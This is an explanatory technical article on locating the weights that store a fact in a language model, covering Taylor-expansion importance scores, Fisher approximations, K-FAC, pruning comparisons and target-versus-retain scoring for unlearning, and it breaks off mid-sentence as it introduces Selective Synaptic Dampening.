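# Finding the weights that store a piece of knowledge in a language model: second-order importance scores and learned sparse masks

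## What it means to find where a model stores a fact

Knowledge localisation is the attempt to find the few weights in a language model that hold a particular piece of knowledge, such as those that let it finish the sentence "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin". A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights are the millions or billions of numbers it learns by training on a large body of text.

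People look for where a model stores a fact mostly for practical reasons. Facts go out of date, and training text contains material that should have been left out. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists personal data, copyrighted works and knowledge that helps with malicious acts. Retraining a large model without this material costs too much. The alternative is to alter the finished model, which Qiu and colleagues split into two decisions, how to modify the weights and which weights to modify. Localisation concerns the choice of weights.

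### From a prompt to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, the list has 768 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to the vector $x$ at every position. With some normalisation steps left out, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write this as

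$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{ffn}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

The attention part moves information between positions. To predict the word after "is", the model needs the vector at that position to contain something about Ireland and something about capitals, and attention brings it there. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, and its output is a sum over neurons:

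$$\text{ffn}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(x \cdot k_j)\, v_j.$$

Neuron $j$ has incoming weights $k_j$ and outgoing weights $v_j$. The model multiplies each entry of $x$ by the matching incoming weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get the neuron's activation. It then multiplies the outgoing weights by the activation and adds the result to the sum. A layer usually has four times as many neurons as the vector has entries, so 3,072 for a vector of length 768 (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

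The loss measures a prediction's error as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If that token is "Dublin", the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. (Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which would be about 1.1 and 100 in these cases.) The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight alone moves a little. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. The gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, and setting a weight to zero can be a large change.

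Work published between 2020 and 2022 pointed to the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, as the most likely place where facts are stored. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described each neuron as a small memory whose incoming weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text and whose outgoing weights are a value that favours certain next words. They also found that hundreds of these memories were active at once in a typical layer, and that in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for individual neurons in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in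 steps and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. For Ireland's capital, this identified two neurons, in layers 9 and 10, which activated strongly on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and hardly at all on some sentences that merely mention both names. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by only 29% on average. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again with noise on the subject's name so that the answer failed, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal vector to its clean value. Restoration had a strong effect just before the answer, as expected, but also in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where feed-forward layers accounted for up to 6.6 percentage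 points of recovered probability and attention for 1.6. Causal tracing tests activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. To connect them with weights, Meng and colleagues edited the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gave a new answer, a method they named ROME.

### The selection problem

An exact statement of the task needs two collections of examples. The target set contains the knowledge in question as prompts with their answers: here "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", and other ways of asking the same thing. Papers on unlearning call it the forget set. The retain set contains examples of what the model should go on knowing and doing. Let $\theta$ be the model's $N$ weights, $L_T$ the average loss on the target set and $L_R$ the average loss on the retain set. For a set $S$ of weights, let $\theta_{-S}$ be the same model with the weights in $S$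 at zero. The problem is then

$$\max_{|S| \le k} \; L_T(\theta_{-S}) - L_T(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_R(\theta_{-S}) - L_R(\theta) \le \varepsilon.$$

The goal is to find the set of at most $k$ weights whose removal most damages the target knowledge while raising the loss on everything else by no more than $\varepsilon$.

Without the bound $\varepsilon$ the task would be trivial, because zeroing the weights that matter for all language raises the loss on "Dublin" along with everything else. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, point out that a search can take a shortcut by suppressing every fact that comes in the same sentence form, or by suppressing language altogether. They therefore include both other facts and ordinary running text in their retain data. The limit $k$ is there because $S$ would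 otherwise include weights that make no difference either way.

Researchers use different versions of this formula. Bayazit and colleagues use a mask $m$ that has a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for each of the others, so the remaining model has the weights $(1-m)\odot\theta$, where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, an unlearning method, multiply the $i$-th weight by $1+\mu$, so removal is the case $\mu=-1$. They also require the weights to minimise the retain loss, not just keep it within a bound. Some researchers don't try to make the target loss as high as possible. A model that gives "Dublin" a probability of one in a billion has not obviously forgotten anything, and a suspicious reader could learn something from the fact that it avoids the word. Bayazit and colleagues instead aim for an even spread of probability over the vocabulary.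 Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, aim for chance level, which is 0.25 on a question with four options.

There are too many possible sets $S$ to test them all. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, count 84,934,656 weights in GPT-2 small that are candidates for removal, excluding the normalisation weights and the embeddings (the tables that translate between tokens and vectors). That makes about 3.6 quadrillion pairs, and the number of ways to choose 1% of the weights has about two million digits. Searching over whole neurons is still infeasible. BERT-base, the model in which Dai and colleagues worked, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total, and their method selected about four per fact. There are some 77 quadrillion sets of four, so the search would take more than two million years at a thousand tests a second. Testing candidates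 one at a time is feasible for neurons, but it can mislead because weights interact. If two weights make the same contribution, removing either one may have almost no effect, while removing both may have a large effect.

One method scores each weight separately by estimating how much the loss would change without it, then selects the $k$ weights with the highest scores. The other replaces the yes-or-no choice of whether to include each weight with a number between 0 and 1, and trains all these numbers together.

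### What "stores" can mean

The selection problem above is to find the weights the model needs. Being necessary is only one sense in which weights might be said to store a fact, and papers use several senses without clearly distinguishing them.

Chang and Bergen define two of them. A set of weights is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set removes the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it to some minimal part of the model, possibly to nothing, produces the behaviour. Their example of sufficiency is a very simple skill, predicting the next word from the current word alone. They set all but 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings in Pythia 1B to zero, and the remaining model's losses still correlated at 0.96 with those of a pure word-pair predictor.

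That test is too strict for facts, because whatever weights connect Ireland with Dublin cannot parse a sentence by themselves. Elhelo and colleagues use a milder version. In a question about France whose answer is Paris, they replace "France" with meaningless placeholder tokens, so that the model can no longer answer. They then copy in the activations that the selected neurons and attention heads had on the intact question. If the model now answers "Paris", those components carry enough information for the rest of the model to recover the answer.

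If a model stores the fact about Dublin in two separate groups of weights, each group is sufficient but neither is necessary, and a search for weights whose removal hurts performance may miss both. Weights can also be necessary without being sufficient. Some attention weights may be needed to bring "Ireland" to the end of the sentence, but they contain nothing about Dublin and work just as well for questions about Ireland's currency. To erase a fact, one would ideally find a set of weights that is complete in Chang and Bergen's sense, which means it contains every weight, backups included, that affects the behaviour under some ablation of the rest. They say that checking completeness is often intractable because it means going through the possible subsets again.

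A third sense is editability, which means that changing a set of weights changes the fact cleanly. According to *LACUNA* (2026), which presents a testbed for unlearning methods, Hase and colleagues showed that success in editing and unlearning does not causally depend on targeting the located weights. Much early work had assumed that necessary weights must be editable ones. Editing other weights might also work, because a feed-forward layer that currently contributes nothing to the answer "Dublin" may still have room for new weights that push towards "Cork".

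### Removing, editing and erasing

The same distinction applies to two ways researchers use a selected set. Ablation sets the selected weights or neurons to zero and measures what the model loses. Because the values are fixed at zero and the model isn't trained further, ablation is a reasonable test of necessity. A restricted update fine-tunes the model, training it a little further while allowing only the selected weights to change. *SIMU* (2025), another paper on unlearning, describes this as the usual form of localisation-informed unlearning and as parameter-efficient. Fine-tuning can give the selected weights any values, so a successful update shows that changing those weights was enough to produce the new behaviour, but not that they stored the fact beforehand.

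Editing aims to replace a model's answer with a specific new one, while erasure, or unlearning, aims only to remove knowledge. The standard of comparison for erasure is a model that never saw the target text, but training one is too expensive for a large language model. Dai and colleagues tried both editing and erasure with their knowledge neurons. To edit a fact, they took the outgoing weights of about four neurons, subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for the new one. The prediction changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended answer in 34.4%. To erase a whole relation, such as people's places of birth, they set the outgoing weights of 20 neurons to zero. Perplexity on birthplaces doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose by about 1%. The erasure was selective, but a starting perplexity of 1,450 means that the model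 already predicted birthplaces poorly. For countries of citizenship, the same operation raised perplexity only from 28 to 38.

### Weights, neurons and layers

A method also has to select a particular kind of unit, such as individual weights, neurons or layers. In a model with vectors of 768 entries, a neuron has 1,536 weights, half incoming and half outgoing, so even four neurons have more than six thousand. The feed-forward part of one layer has about 4.7 million. Many recent models use a gated design with an extra matrix of weights, which makes each neuron larger. Causal tracing identifies layers and token positions, which is precise enough to guide an edit like ROME's but far too coarse to identify individual weights.

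Bayazit and colleagues compare the finer units, neurons and single weights. Neurons tend to take part in many unrelated behaviours, so removing one to erase the fact about Dublin is likely to damage others. Single weights allow a cleaner separation in principle, but many are redundant, and choosing freely among millions of them can overfit the few prompts in the target set. Neither unit seemed clearly better, so they tried both. A selected set of "1%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is 1% of the neurons or of the weights.

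### A sentence or a fact

The target can be a string of words or a fact. Qiu and colleagues note that most unlearning requests concern particular text sequences, such as a passage from a novel or someone's address. A model has memorised such a sequence if some prompt makes it reproduce the text word for word. Requests to remove everything about a person or a book are harder, since that knowledge is entangled with other knowledge.

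If a model can produce the fact about Dublin in only one wording, it has just memorised a sentence. Dai and colleagues therefore used several differently worded prompts for each fact, nine on average, and kept only neurons that scored highly across most of them. Even that may define a fact too narrowly. Elhelo and colleagues followed a model with seven billion weights through 105 checkpoints of its training and tested 230 facts in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging a statement true or false. If all formats drew on one store, a fact the model could already retrieve in one format should appear in any other format it had broadly mastered. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this, the fact had not appeared by the expected point. If a target set contains only sentences to complete, removing the weights it identifies may therefore impair the model's ability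 to complete sentences about Dublin but leave it able to pick Dublin from a list.

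## Estimating a weight's importance from a Taylor expansion

An importance score estimates how much the loss would increase if a single weight were set to zero. Measuring this directly would require zeroing each weight in turn and running the model on the target set each time, or about 85 million runs for GPT-2 small. A Taylor expansion estimates this increase from derivatives at the model's current weights, and one gradient computation gives the first derivative for every weight.

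### The score

If each weight $\theta_i$ changes by an amount $\delta_i$, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta+\delta) = L(\theta) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j + \dots$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient's entry for weight $i$, the slope of the loss in that direction. $H_{ij}$ is an entry of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and gives the rate at which $g_i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. The dots stand for terms with third and higher derivatives. Zeroing weight $i$ and leaving the others alone means $\delta_i=-\theta_i$, with every other $\delta$ at zero, so that

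$$\Delta L_i \approx -g_i\theta_i + \tfrac12 H_{ii}\theta_i^2.$$

The first term is slope times distance. It is positive when moving the weight towards zero raises the loss, and negative when the weight currently makes the right answer less likely. The second term corrects for the change in slope as the weight moves. If the loss curves upwards around the weight's current value, as it does at a minimum, $H_{ii}$ is positive and the correction adds to the score.

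Including the correction can reverse a ranking, as with these two invented weights:

| Weight | $\theta$ | $g$ | $H$ | First-order term | Second-order term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | −2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Weight B is twice as important as weight A by the first-order term alone, but A is almost three times as important as B once the curvature is included. Both weights have the same curvature, but A is five times as far from zero, and the second-order term grows with the square of that distance.

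The score ignores third and higher derivatives, so it is accurate only if the curvature stays roughly constant between $\theta_i$ and zero. Adding the scores of several weights to predict the effect of removing them all also ignores the cross term $H_{ij}\theta_i\theta_j$ for every pair. Weights that act jointly can therefore each have a low score even when removing them together has a large effect.

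### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

The formula comes from pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller. Pruning deletes the weights with the lowest scores, whereas localisation selects those with the highest. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), made three simplifications. They took the network to be fully trained, so that the loss is at a minimum and $g=0$. They dropped the cross terms, which amounts to treating the Hessian as diagonal, and they dropped everything beyond second order. What remains is

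$$s_i = \tfrac12 H_{ii}\theta_i^2.$$

Their test network read handwritten digits from postal codes and had 2,578 weights. Its full Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, too many to compute at the time, but computing the diagonal took only about as much computation as a gradient. Deleting weights in order of this score damaged the network much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The sum of the scores also predicted the rise in loss well until about 800 weights, or 30%, had been deleted. Beyond that, the prediction was too low. Le Cun and colleagues attributed the gap to the cross terms and, once larger weights were being deleted, to the higher-order terms. Localisation removes the highest-scoring weights first, and many of these are large, so higher-order terms may matter from the first weight removed.

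The assumption that $g=0$ also transfers badly to a single fact. At the end of training, the gradient of the average loss over the whole corpus may be close to zero because the gradients of different examples largely cancel. The gradient on "The capital of Ireland is" alone can still be far from zero, which is a reason to keep the first-order term when scoring weights for one fact. Even in ordinary pruning, *WoodFisher* (Singh and Alistarh, 2020) gained accuracy by keeping this term, which also made it possible to prune networks that had not finished training.

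Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), kept the full Hessian and let the other weights adjust when one disappears. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, looks for the change $\delta$ that sets weight $i$ to zero at the least cost:

$$\min_\delta\ \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_i=-\theta_i.$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint gives $H\delta+\lambda e_i=0$, where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Hence $\delta=-\lambda H^{-1}e_i$, and the constraint fixes $\lambda=\theta_i/[H^{-1}]_{ii}$. Substituting back yields the adjustment and its cost:

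$$\delta = -\frac{\theta_i}{[H^{-1}]_{ii}}\,H^{-1}e_i, \qquad s_i=\frac{\theta_i^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

If two weights both equal 0.5 and their Hessian has 4s on the diagonal and 3s off it, Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a score of 0.5, the estimated increase in loss from deleting it. Optimal Brain Surgeon raises the second weight to 0.875 when it deletes the first, which lowers the estimated increase to about 0.22.

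Hassibi and Stork tested Optimal Brain Surgeon on a nine-weight network that had learned exclusive-or (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). They trained the network from several starting points and deleted one weight each time. Optimal Brain Surgeon chose a dispensable weight in every run. In some runs the other two criteria, magnitude and Optimal Brain Damage, removed a weight the network needed, and retraining could not recover the function. On three small benchmark problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon produced networks that matched the accuracy of earlier ones with only 10% to 38% as many weights. Hassibi and Stork also found large off-diagonal entries in the Hessian for every problem they examined.

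Ablation, unlike Optimal Brain Surgeon, doesn't adjust the other weights to compensate, so when a single weight is removed, the diagonal entry is the only curvature that matters. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives a low score to a weight that the model currently uses to produce "Dublin" if changes to neighbouring weights could make up for its removal, even though zeroing it alone would increase the loss. The score is closer to the increase in loss after the rest of the model has adapted. This could be useful for judging whether knowledge might come back after erasure, but it's a different quantity from the one in the selection problem.

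### Squared gradients in place of curvature

In their original form, neither method scales to a language model. For the 85 million candidate weights of GPT-2 small, the Hessian has about 7.2 quadrillion entries, which take up 29 petabytes at four bytes each. Hassibi and Stork's procedure for building the inverse Hessian requires computation proportional to the number of entries for every training example. Singh and Alistarh made a similar procedure practical for networks with millions of weights by keeping only small blocks along the Hessian's diagonal, and 100 to 400 examples were enough to estimate these blocks.

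Most current work replaces the Hessian with some form of Fisher information, which needs only gradients. For a single weight, with the average running over prompts $x_n$, it is

$$F_{ii} = \frac1N\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y|x_n)}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x_n)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The answer $y$ here comes from the model's own predictions. If the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.9, the formula multiplies the squared gradient for "Dublin" by 0.9 and the squared gradient for every other word by that word's own, smaller probability. The empirical Fisher takes a shortcut and uses only the answer $y_n$ in the data, so it is the plain average of squared gradients:

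$$\hat F_{ii} = \frac1N\sum_n g_{n,i}^2.$$

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, stress that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a sample estimate of the Fisher information, because the answers come from a different distribution.

The difference is easiest to see when the model has only two possible answers. Let $z$ be the logit margin, the raw score (logit) that the model gives the right answer minus the raw score it gives the wrong one. The right answer's probability is then $p=\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function, and the loss is $-\log p$. With primes for derivatives with respect to one weight,

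$$g=-(1-p)\,z', \qquad H=p(1-p)\,z'^2-(1-p)\,z'',$$

$$F=p(1-p)\,z'^2, \qquad \hat F=(1-p)^2 z'^2.$$

Dropping the part of the Hessian $H$ that involves $z''$, the curvature of the network's output, leaves the Gauss-Newton approximation. Kunstner and colleagues show that this approximation equals the Fisher information exactly for the usual language-model loss. They also show that the dropped part vanishes as the model approaches a perfect fit to the data. But every term of $H$ has a factor of $(1-p)$, so the remaining part shrinks too, and the error can stay large relative to it.

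The empirical Fisher equals the Fisher information multiplied by $(1-p)/p$. The two agree at $p=0.5$. At $p=0.9$ the empirical version is too small by a factor of 9, and at $p=0.01$ it is too large by a factor of 99. Its average over a target set therefore gives the most weight to the facts to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

According to Kunstner and colleagues, the empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher only if the model can represent the real distribution of the data and has seen enough data for its size, which they think is unlikely in practice. In a network flexible enough to fit its training data almost perfectly, the individual gradients shrink towards zero, and so does the empirical Fisher. Singh and Alistarh replied that individual gradients had not vanished in the image classifiers they studied. For a small classifier, they could compute the Hessian itself.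 Its large and small entries were in the same places as those of the empirical Fisher, and the two matrices differed mainly in overall scale. A common scale factor doesn't affect a ranking, but $(1-p)/p$ is not a common factor because it changes from prompt to prompt.

Substituting the empirical Fisher into Optimal Brain Damage gives

$$\tfrac12\hat F_{ii}\theta_i^2=\frac1{2N}\sum_n (g_{n,i}\theta_i)^2.$$

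This score is half the average square of the first-order term. With a single prompt, it ranks the weights in the same order as $|g_i\theta_i|$. The two weights in the earlier example would score 0.005 (A) and 0.02 (B), so B ranks above A again, without the reversal that curvature caused. Papers often call this a second-order score, although it contains no second derivatives.

A squared-gradient score differs from an ordinary first-order score when there are several prompts. If a weight's gradient is +1 on one prompt and −1 on another, the average gradient is zero, and so is the first-order score, but the average squared gradient is 1. The squared-gradient score therefore detects weights that matter to individual prompts even when their gradients cancel in the average.

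Kunstner and colleagues point out that an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher information takes no more computation than the empirical one. For each prompt, one samples an answer from the model's predictions instead of using the recorded answer. The squares of the resulting first derivatives then estimate curvature on average. It is less clear whether this improves the selection of weights. Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, tried both versions and got similar results.

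Sung and colleagues scored each weight by its squared gradient on a task, leaving out the weight's value $\theta_i$, and fine-tuned only the weights with the highest scores. Updating 0.5% of the weights of BERT-large this way matched ordinary fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks. Omitting $\theta_i$ makes sense when choosing which weights to update, since a weight that is now zero may be a good one to change. It makes less sense when looking for what a model has stored, because removing a weight that is already zero does nothing, however large its gradient.

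### Recycled optimiser statistics

Many training runs already produce squared gradients that can be reused with little extra computation. Adam, the most common training algorithm, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and uses it to set the size of that weight's updates. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) tested this average as a replacement for the empirical Fisher in six settings. It performed slightly worse in pruning an image classifier, better in merging several models into one, and about the same in most other settings. Loading the stored averages took less than a second, while computing the empirical Fisher took from 2.5 seconds in the pruning experiment to more than 14 hours in an experiment that measured the similarity between tasks.

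The two quantities differ because Adam averages the gradients over a batch of examples before squaring the result, so opposite gradients in one batch cancel. Its running average also includes gradients from earlier steps, when the weights had other values. A bigger difficulty for localisation is that the stored average describes the text the model was training on, so after general pretraining it contains nothing specific to Dublin. One would have to fine-tune on the target fact first, or compute fresh squared gradients on the target set. Developers also rarely publish optimiser states, as Li and colleagues note.

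### K-FAC

A diagonal approximation ignores interactions between weights. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps some of them while remaining a manageable size. Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to speed up training. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) list later uses in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, including pruning, merging models and tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples.

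The method handles each weight matrix separately. Suppose a layer computes $s=Wa$ from its input $a$, and let $b$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $s$. The gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is then $b_i a_j$. An entry of the Fisher matrix is the average product of two such gradients, and K-FAC splits that average in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_i b_k\, a_j a_l\,]\approx \mathbb{E}[\,b_i b_k\,]\;\mathbb{E}[\,a_j a_l\,].$$

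If $G$ is the matrix of averages of $b_ib_k$ and $A$ is the matrix of averages of $a_ja_l$, the layer's block is the Kronecker product $G\otimes A$, which contains one copy of $A$ for each entry of $G$, multiplied by that entry. As *Scalable and Practical Natural Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning* (2020) explains, splitting the block this way amounts to assuming that the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its output.

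The saving is large. The incoming weights of one feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small form a matrix of 768 by 3,072, or about 2.4 million weights. Their full Fisher block would have 5.6 trillion entries, while $A$ and $G$ together have about ten million. The inverse is equally convenient, because it is the product of the two small inverses, a property that *Scalable Natural Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Practice* (2018) uses to invert the Fisher matrix one layer at a time. The Optimal Brain Surgeon score for a single weight then becomes

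$$s_{ij}=\frac{W_{ij}^2}{2\,[G^{-1}]_{ii}\,[A^{-1}]_{jj}}.$$

Martens and Grosse put the cost of their updates at only several times that of an ordinary gradient step.

The independence assumption can make it harder to tell facts apart. Imagine a layer with two inputs and two outputs. On prompts about Ireland, only input 1 is active and only output 1 has a gradient. On prompts about France, the same holds for input 2 and output 2. The weights from input 1 to output 2 and from input 2 to output 1 never have a gradient, so their exact Fisher information is zero. With equal numbers of both prompts, K-FAC assigns 0.25 to all four weights, because it averages inputs and gradients separately and loses the link between country and answer. This is less of a problem for a target set with only one fact than for a retain set with thousands.

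K-FAC estimates curvature if the answers used to compute $b$ come from the model's own predictions, because $G\otimes A$ then approximates the Fisher information. Kunstner and colleagues mention that some later implementations used the recorded answers instead, which makes K-FAC a compressed empirical Fisher.

| Score | Formula for weight $i$ | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert\theta_i\rvert$ | No derivatives |
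| First-order | $\lvert g_i\theta_i\rvert$ | Gradients |
| Optimal Brain Damage | $\tfrac12H_{ii}\theta_i^2$ | Second derivatives |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | $\theta_i^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{ii})$ | Curvature; in practice a Gauss-Newton or Fisher approximation |
| Empirical Fisher | $\tfrac12\hat F_{ii}\theta_i^2$ | Squared gradients only |
| Adam's running average $v$ | $\tfrac12v_i\theta_i^2$ | Squared gradients only |
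| Sung and colleagues' mask | $\hat F_{ii}$ | Squared gradients only, without the weight's value |
| K-FAC | As above, for one layer at a time | Gradients; estimates curvature if the model supplies the answers |

### A comparison of pruning criteria from 2026

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, compared magnitude, first-order and "second-order" scores under otherwise identical conditions. They removed weights gradually from OPT-125M, a small language model, and trained the remaining weights as they went. For each criterion they either removed the same share of every layer or ranked all weights in one global list. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 27.60 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. After pruning, the perplexities were as follows (lower is better):

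| Criterion | 70% removed, by layer | 70% removed, global | 90% removed, by layer | 90% removed, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 32.44 | 34.54 | 47.62 | 54.79 |
| First-order | 36.61 | 36.49 | 56.32 | 54.30 |
| "Second-order" | 31.28 | 30.77 | 44.49 | 43.84 |

The second-order criterion performed best in every comparison, and no other criterion consistently beat magnitude. Ranking all the weights in one list improved the second-order criterion's results but worsened magnitude's. Typical weight sizes differ between parts of the network, so a global ranking by magnitude removed nearly all the weights from some attention matrices.

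These results are weaker evidence that curvature helps than the names "first-order" and "second-order" imply. The second-order score was $\tfrac12v_i\theta_i^2$, where $v_i$ is Adam's running average of squared gradients, so it contained no second derivatives. The first-order score used Adam's running average of the gradient. Near the end of training, gradients from different batches largely cancel when averaged, which squared gradients cannot do because they are never negative. The comparison may therefore mostly show that averaging the squared gradients works better than squaring the average gradient. Jang and colleagues also recomputed the squared gradients on up to 2,048 text samples and found no consistent improvement, but they did not test the actual Hessian diagonal.

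A score that is good for pruning could be poor for localisation, and vice versa. Pruning 70% of the weights requires a score that separates out the large majority that the model can do without on ordinary text, while localisation requires one that ranks the few weights most important to a single fact above all the others. Retraining the remaining weights after pruning also repairs some of the score's mistakes, and ablation has no such step.

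Removing weights can hurt a model's factual recall even when its perplexity rises only modestly. When Jang and colleagues removed 70% of the weights of Qwen3-8B, its perplexity rose from 6.93 to 9.00, but its accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions to answer from memory, fell from 25.9% to 14.4%. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy was 5.6%. The weights that seem dispensable on general text therefore probably include many that the model needs to recall particular facts.

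### Facts the model knows too well

Scores based on the loss can underestimate the importance of weights that store well-memorised facts. Once the model assigns "Dublin" a probability close to 1, small changes to its weights barely affect the loss. The gradient and curvature are therefore close to zero, even for a weight whose removal would stop the model from giving that answer.

A model with a single weight shows how severe this can be. Let the logit margin be $7\theta$, so that $L=-\log\sigma(7\theta)$, and let $\theta=1$. The right answer has a probability of $\sigma(7)\approx0.9991$. The derivatives are

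$$g=-7(1-p)\approx-0.0064,\qquad H=49\,p(1-p)\approx0.0446,$$

and the estimated effect of removing the weight is

$$-g\theta+\tfrac12H\theta^2\approx0.0064+0.0223\approx0.029.$$

Setting $\theta=0$ makes the two answers equally likely, so the loss rises from about 0.001 to $\log2\approx0.693$. The true change is therefore about 0.692, 24 times the estimate. The loss is almost flat at $\theta=1$ and bends upwards only nearer zero, so the first two derivatives at $\theta=1$ don't capture enough of the bend. The empirical Fisher score, $\tfrac12g^2\theta^2$, is a far worse estimate, at about 0.00002.

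For a fact that the model only half knows, let the margin be $\theta$ instead of $7\theta$, again with $\theta=1$. The right answer then has a probability of 0.73. The second-order estimate is 0.367 and the true change is 0.380, so the approximation works well here. But this weight scores nearly 13 times as high as the one behind the well-known fact, although removing it does only about half as much damage.

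Within a single prompt, the factor $(1-p)$ multiplies the gradient of every weight, so near-certainty shrinks all the first-order scores together and leaves their order unchanged. But when a target set combines prompts that the model answers with different degrees of confidence, the uncertain ones dominate the average. The shrinkage also affects any method that compares scores on the target set with scores on a retain set. A verbatim passage that the model reproduces with near-certainty will have low scores almost everywhere, while ordinary text, which is never fully predictable, still produces sizeable gradients.

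Estimating the true Fisher information by sampling answers from the model's own predictions helps only a little. In the example, the exact Fisher information equals the Hessian and is about 1,100 times the empirical Fisher. But the model gives the wrong answer in only about one draw in 1,100. With a hundred draws, there is a 91% chance that none gives the wrong answer, and then the estimate is as small as the empirical Fisher.

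A simple remedy is to score the logit margin itself. In the example, its derivative is 7 and its curvature is zero, so the first-order estimate of the drop, 7, is exact. In a real network the margin is not linear in each weight, but it has no upper limit, so it need not level off as the probability nears 1. Using the margin still requires choosing a wrong answer to compare with. A fall from 20 to 13 also gets the same score as a fall from 7 to 0, although the model would still answer "Dublin" with near-certainty after the first. The score measures how much a weight contributes to an answer, which can differ from how much the answer depends on that weight.

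Another remedy is to follow the loss all the way to zero. For one weight, with the others fixed,

$$L(0)-L(\theta_i)=-\int_0^1\theta_i\,g_i(t\theta_i)\,dt,$$

where $g_i(t\theta_i)$ is the gradient after shrinking the weight to a fraction $t$ of its value. This is exact, and a few points along the path give a usable approximation. Taking the gradient at $t=0.125$, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 in the example yields 0.659, against a true value of 0.692. Dai and colleagues used the same idea for their knowledge neurons, with a neuron's activation in place of a weight and the answer's probability in place of the loss.

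Each weight needs its own path, so computing gradients at four points for each of 85 million weights would take 340 million gradient computations, more work than zeroing the weights one at a time. Shrinking a group of weights together lets them share the computation, and their contributions then add up to the exact effect of removing the group. But each weight's share depends on the values of the others along the path, and if the group is large, the path passes through models that can no longer produce language. A compromise that takes less computation is to use a Taylor score to shortlist weights, then zero each one separately and measure the loss. This takes a thousand rounds for a shortlist of a thousand weights. It corrects the scores of weights on the list but cannot recover any that the first ranking missed.

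## Scoring weights for one piece of knowledge and not for everything

A score computed only on the target set also picks out weights that the model needs for every sentence. Suppose one weight scores 8 on the target set and 10 on the retain set, while another scores 2 and 0.02. The first weight ranks higher on the target set alone, but the second is the better candidate for storing the fact, because its score is a hundred times higher on the target set than on the retain set.

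Most methods that correct for general importance compute gradients on both sets of examples. They differ in how they combine these gradients, and some combinations don't do what their designers intended.

### Dividing one Fisher score by another

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, developed the ratio approach for image classifiers. Their method starts from a trained model, a target set and the training data, and it needs no further training. It computes the diagonal Fisher information of every weight from squared gradients, once on the target set ($F^T_i$) and once on all the training data ($F^{\text{all}}_i$). It then shrinks the weights whose ratio exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

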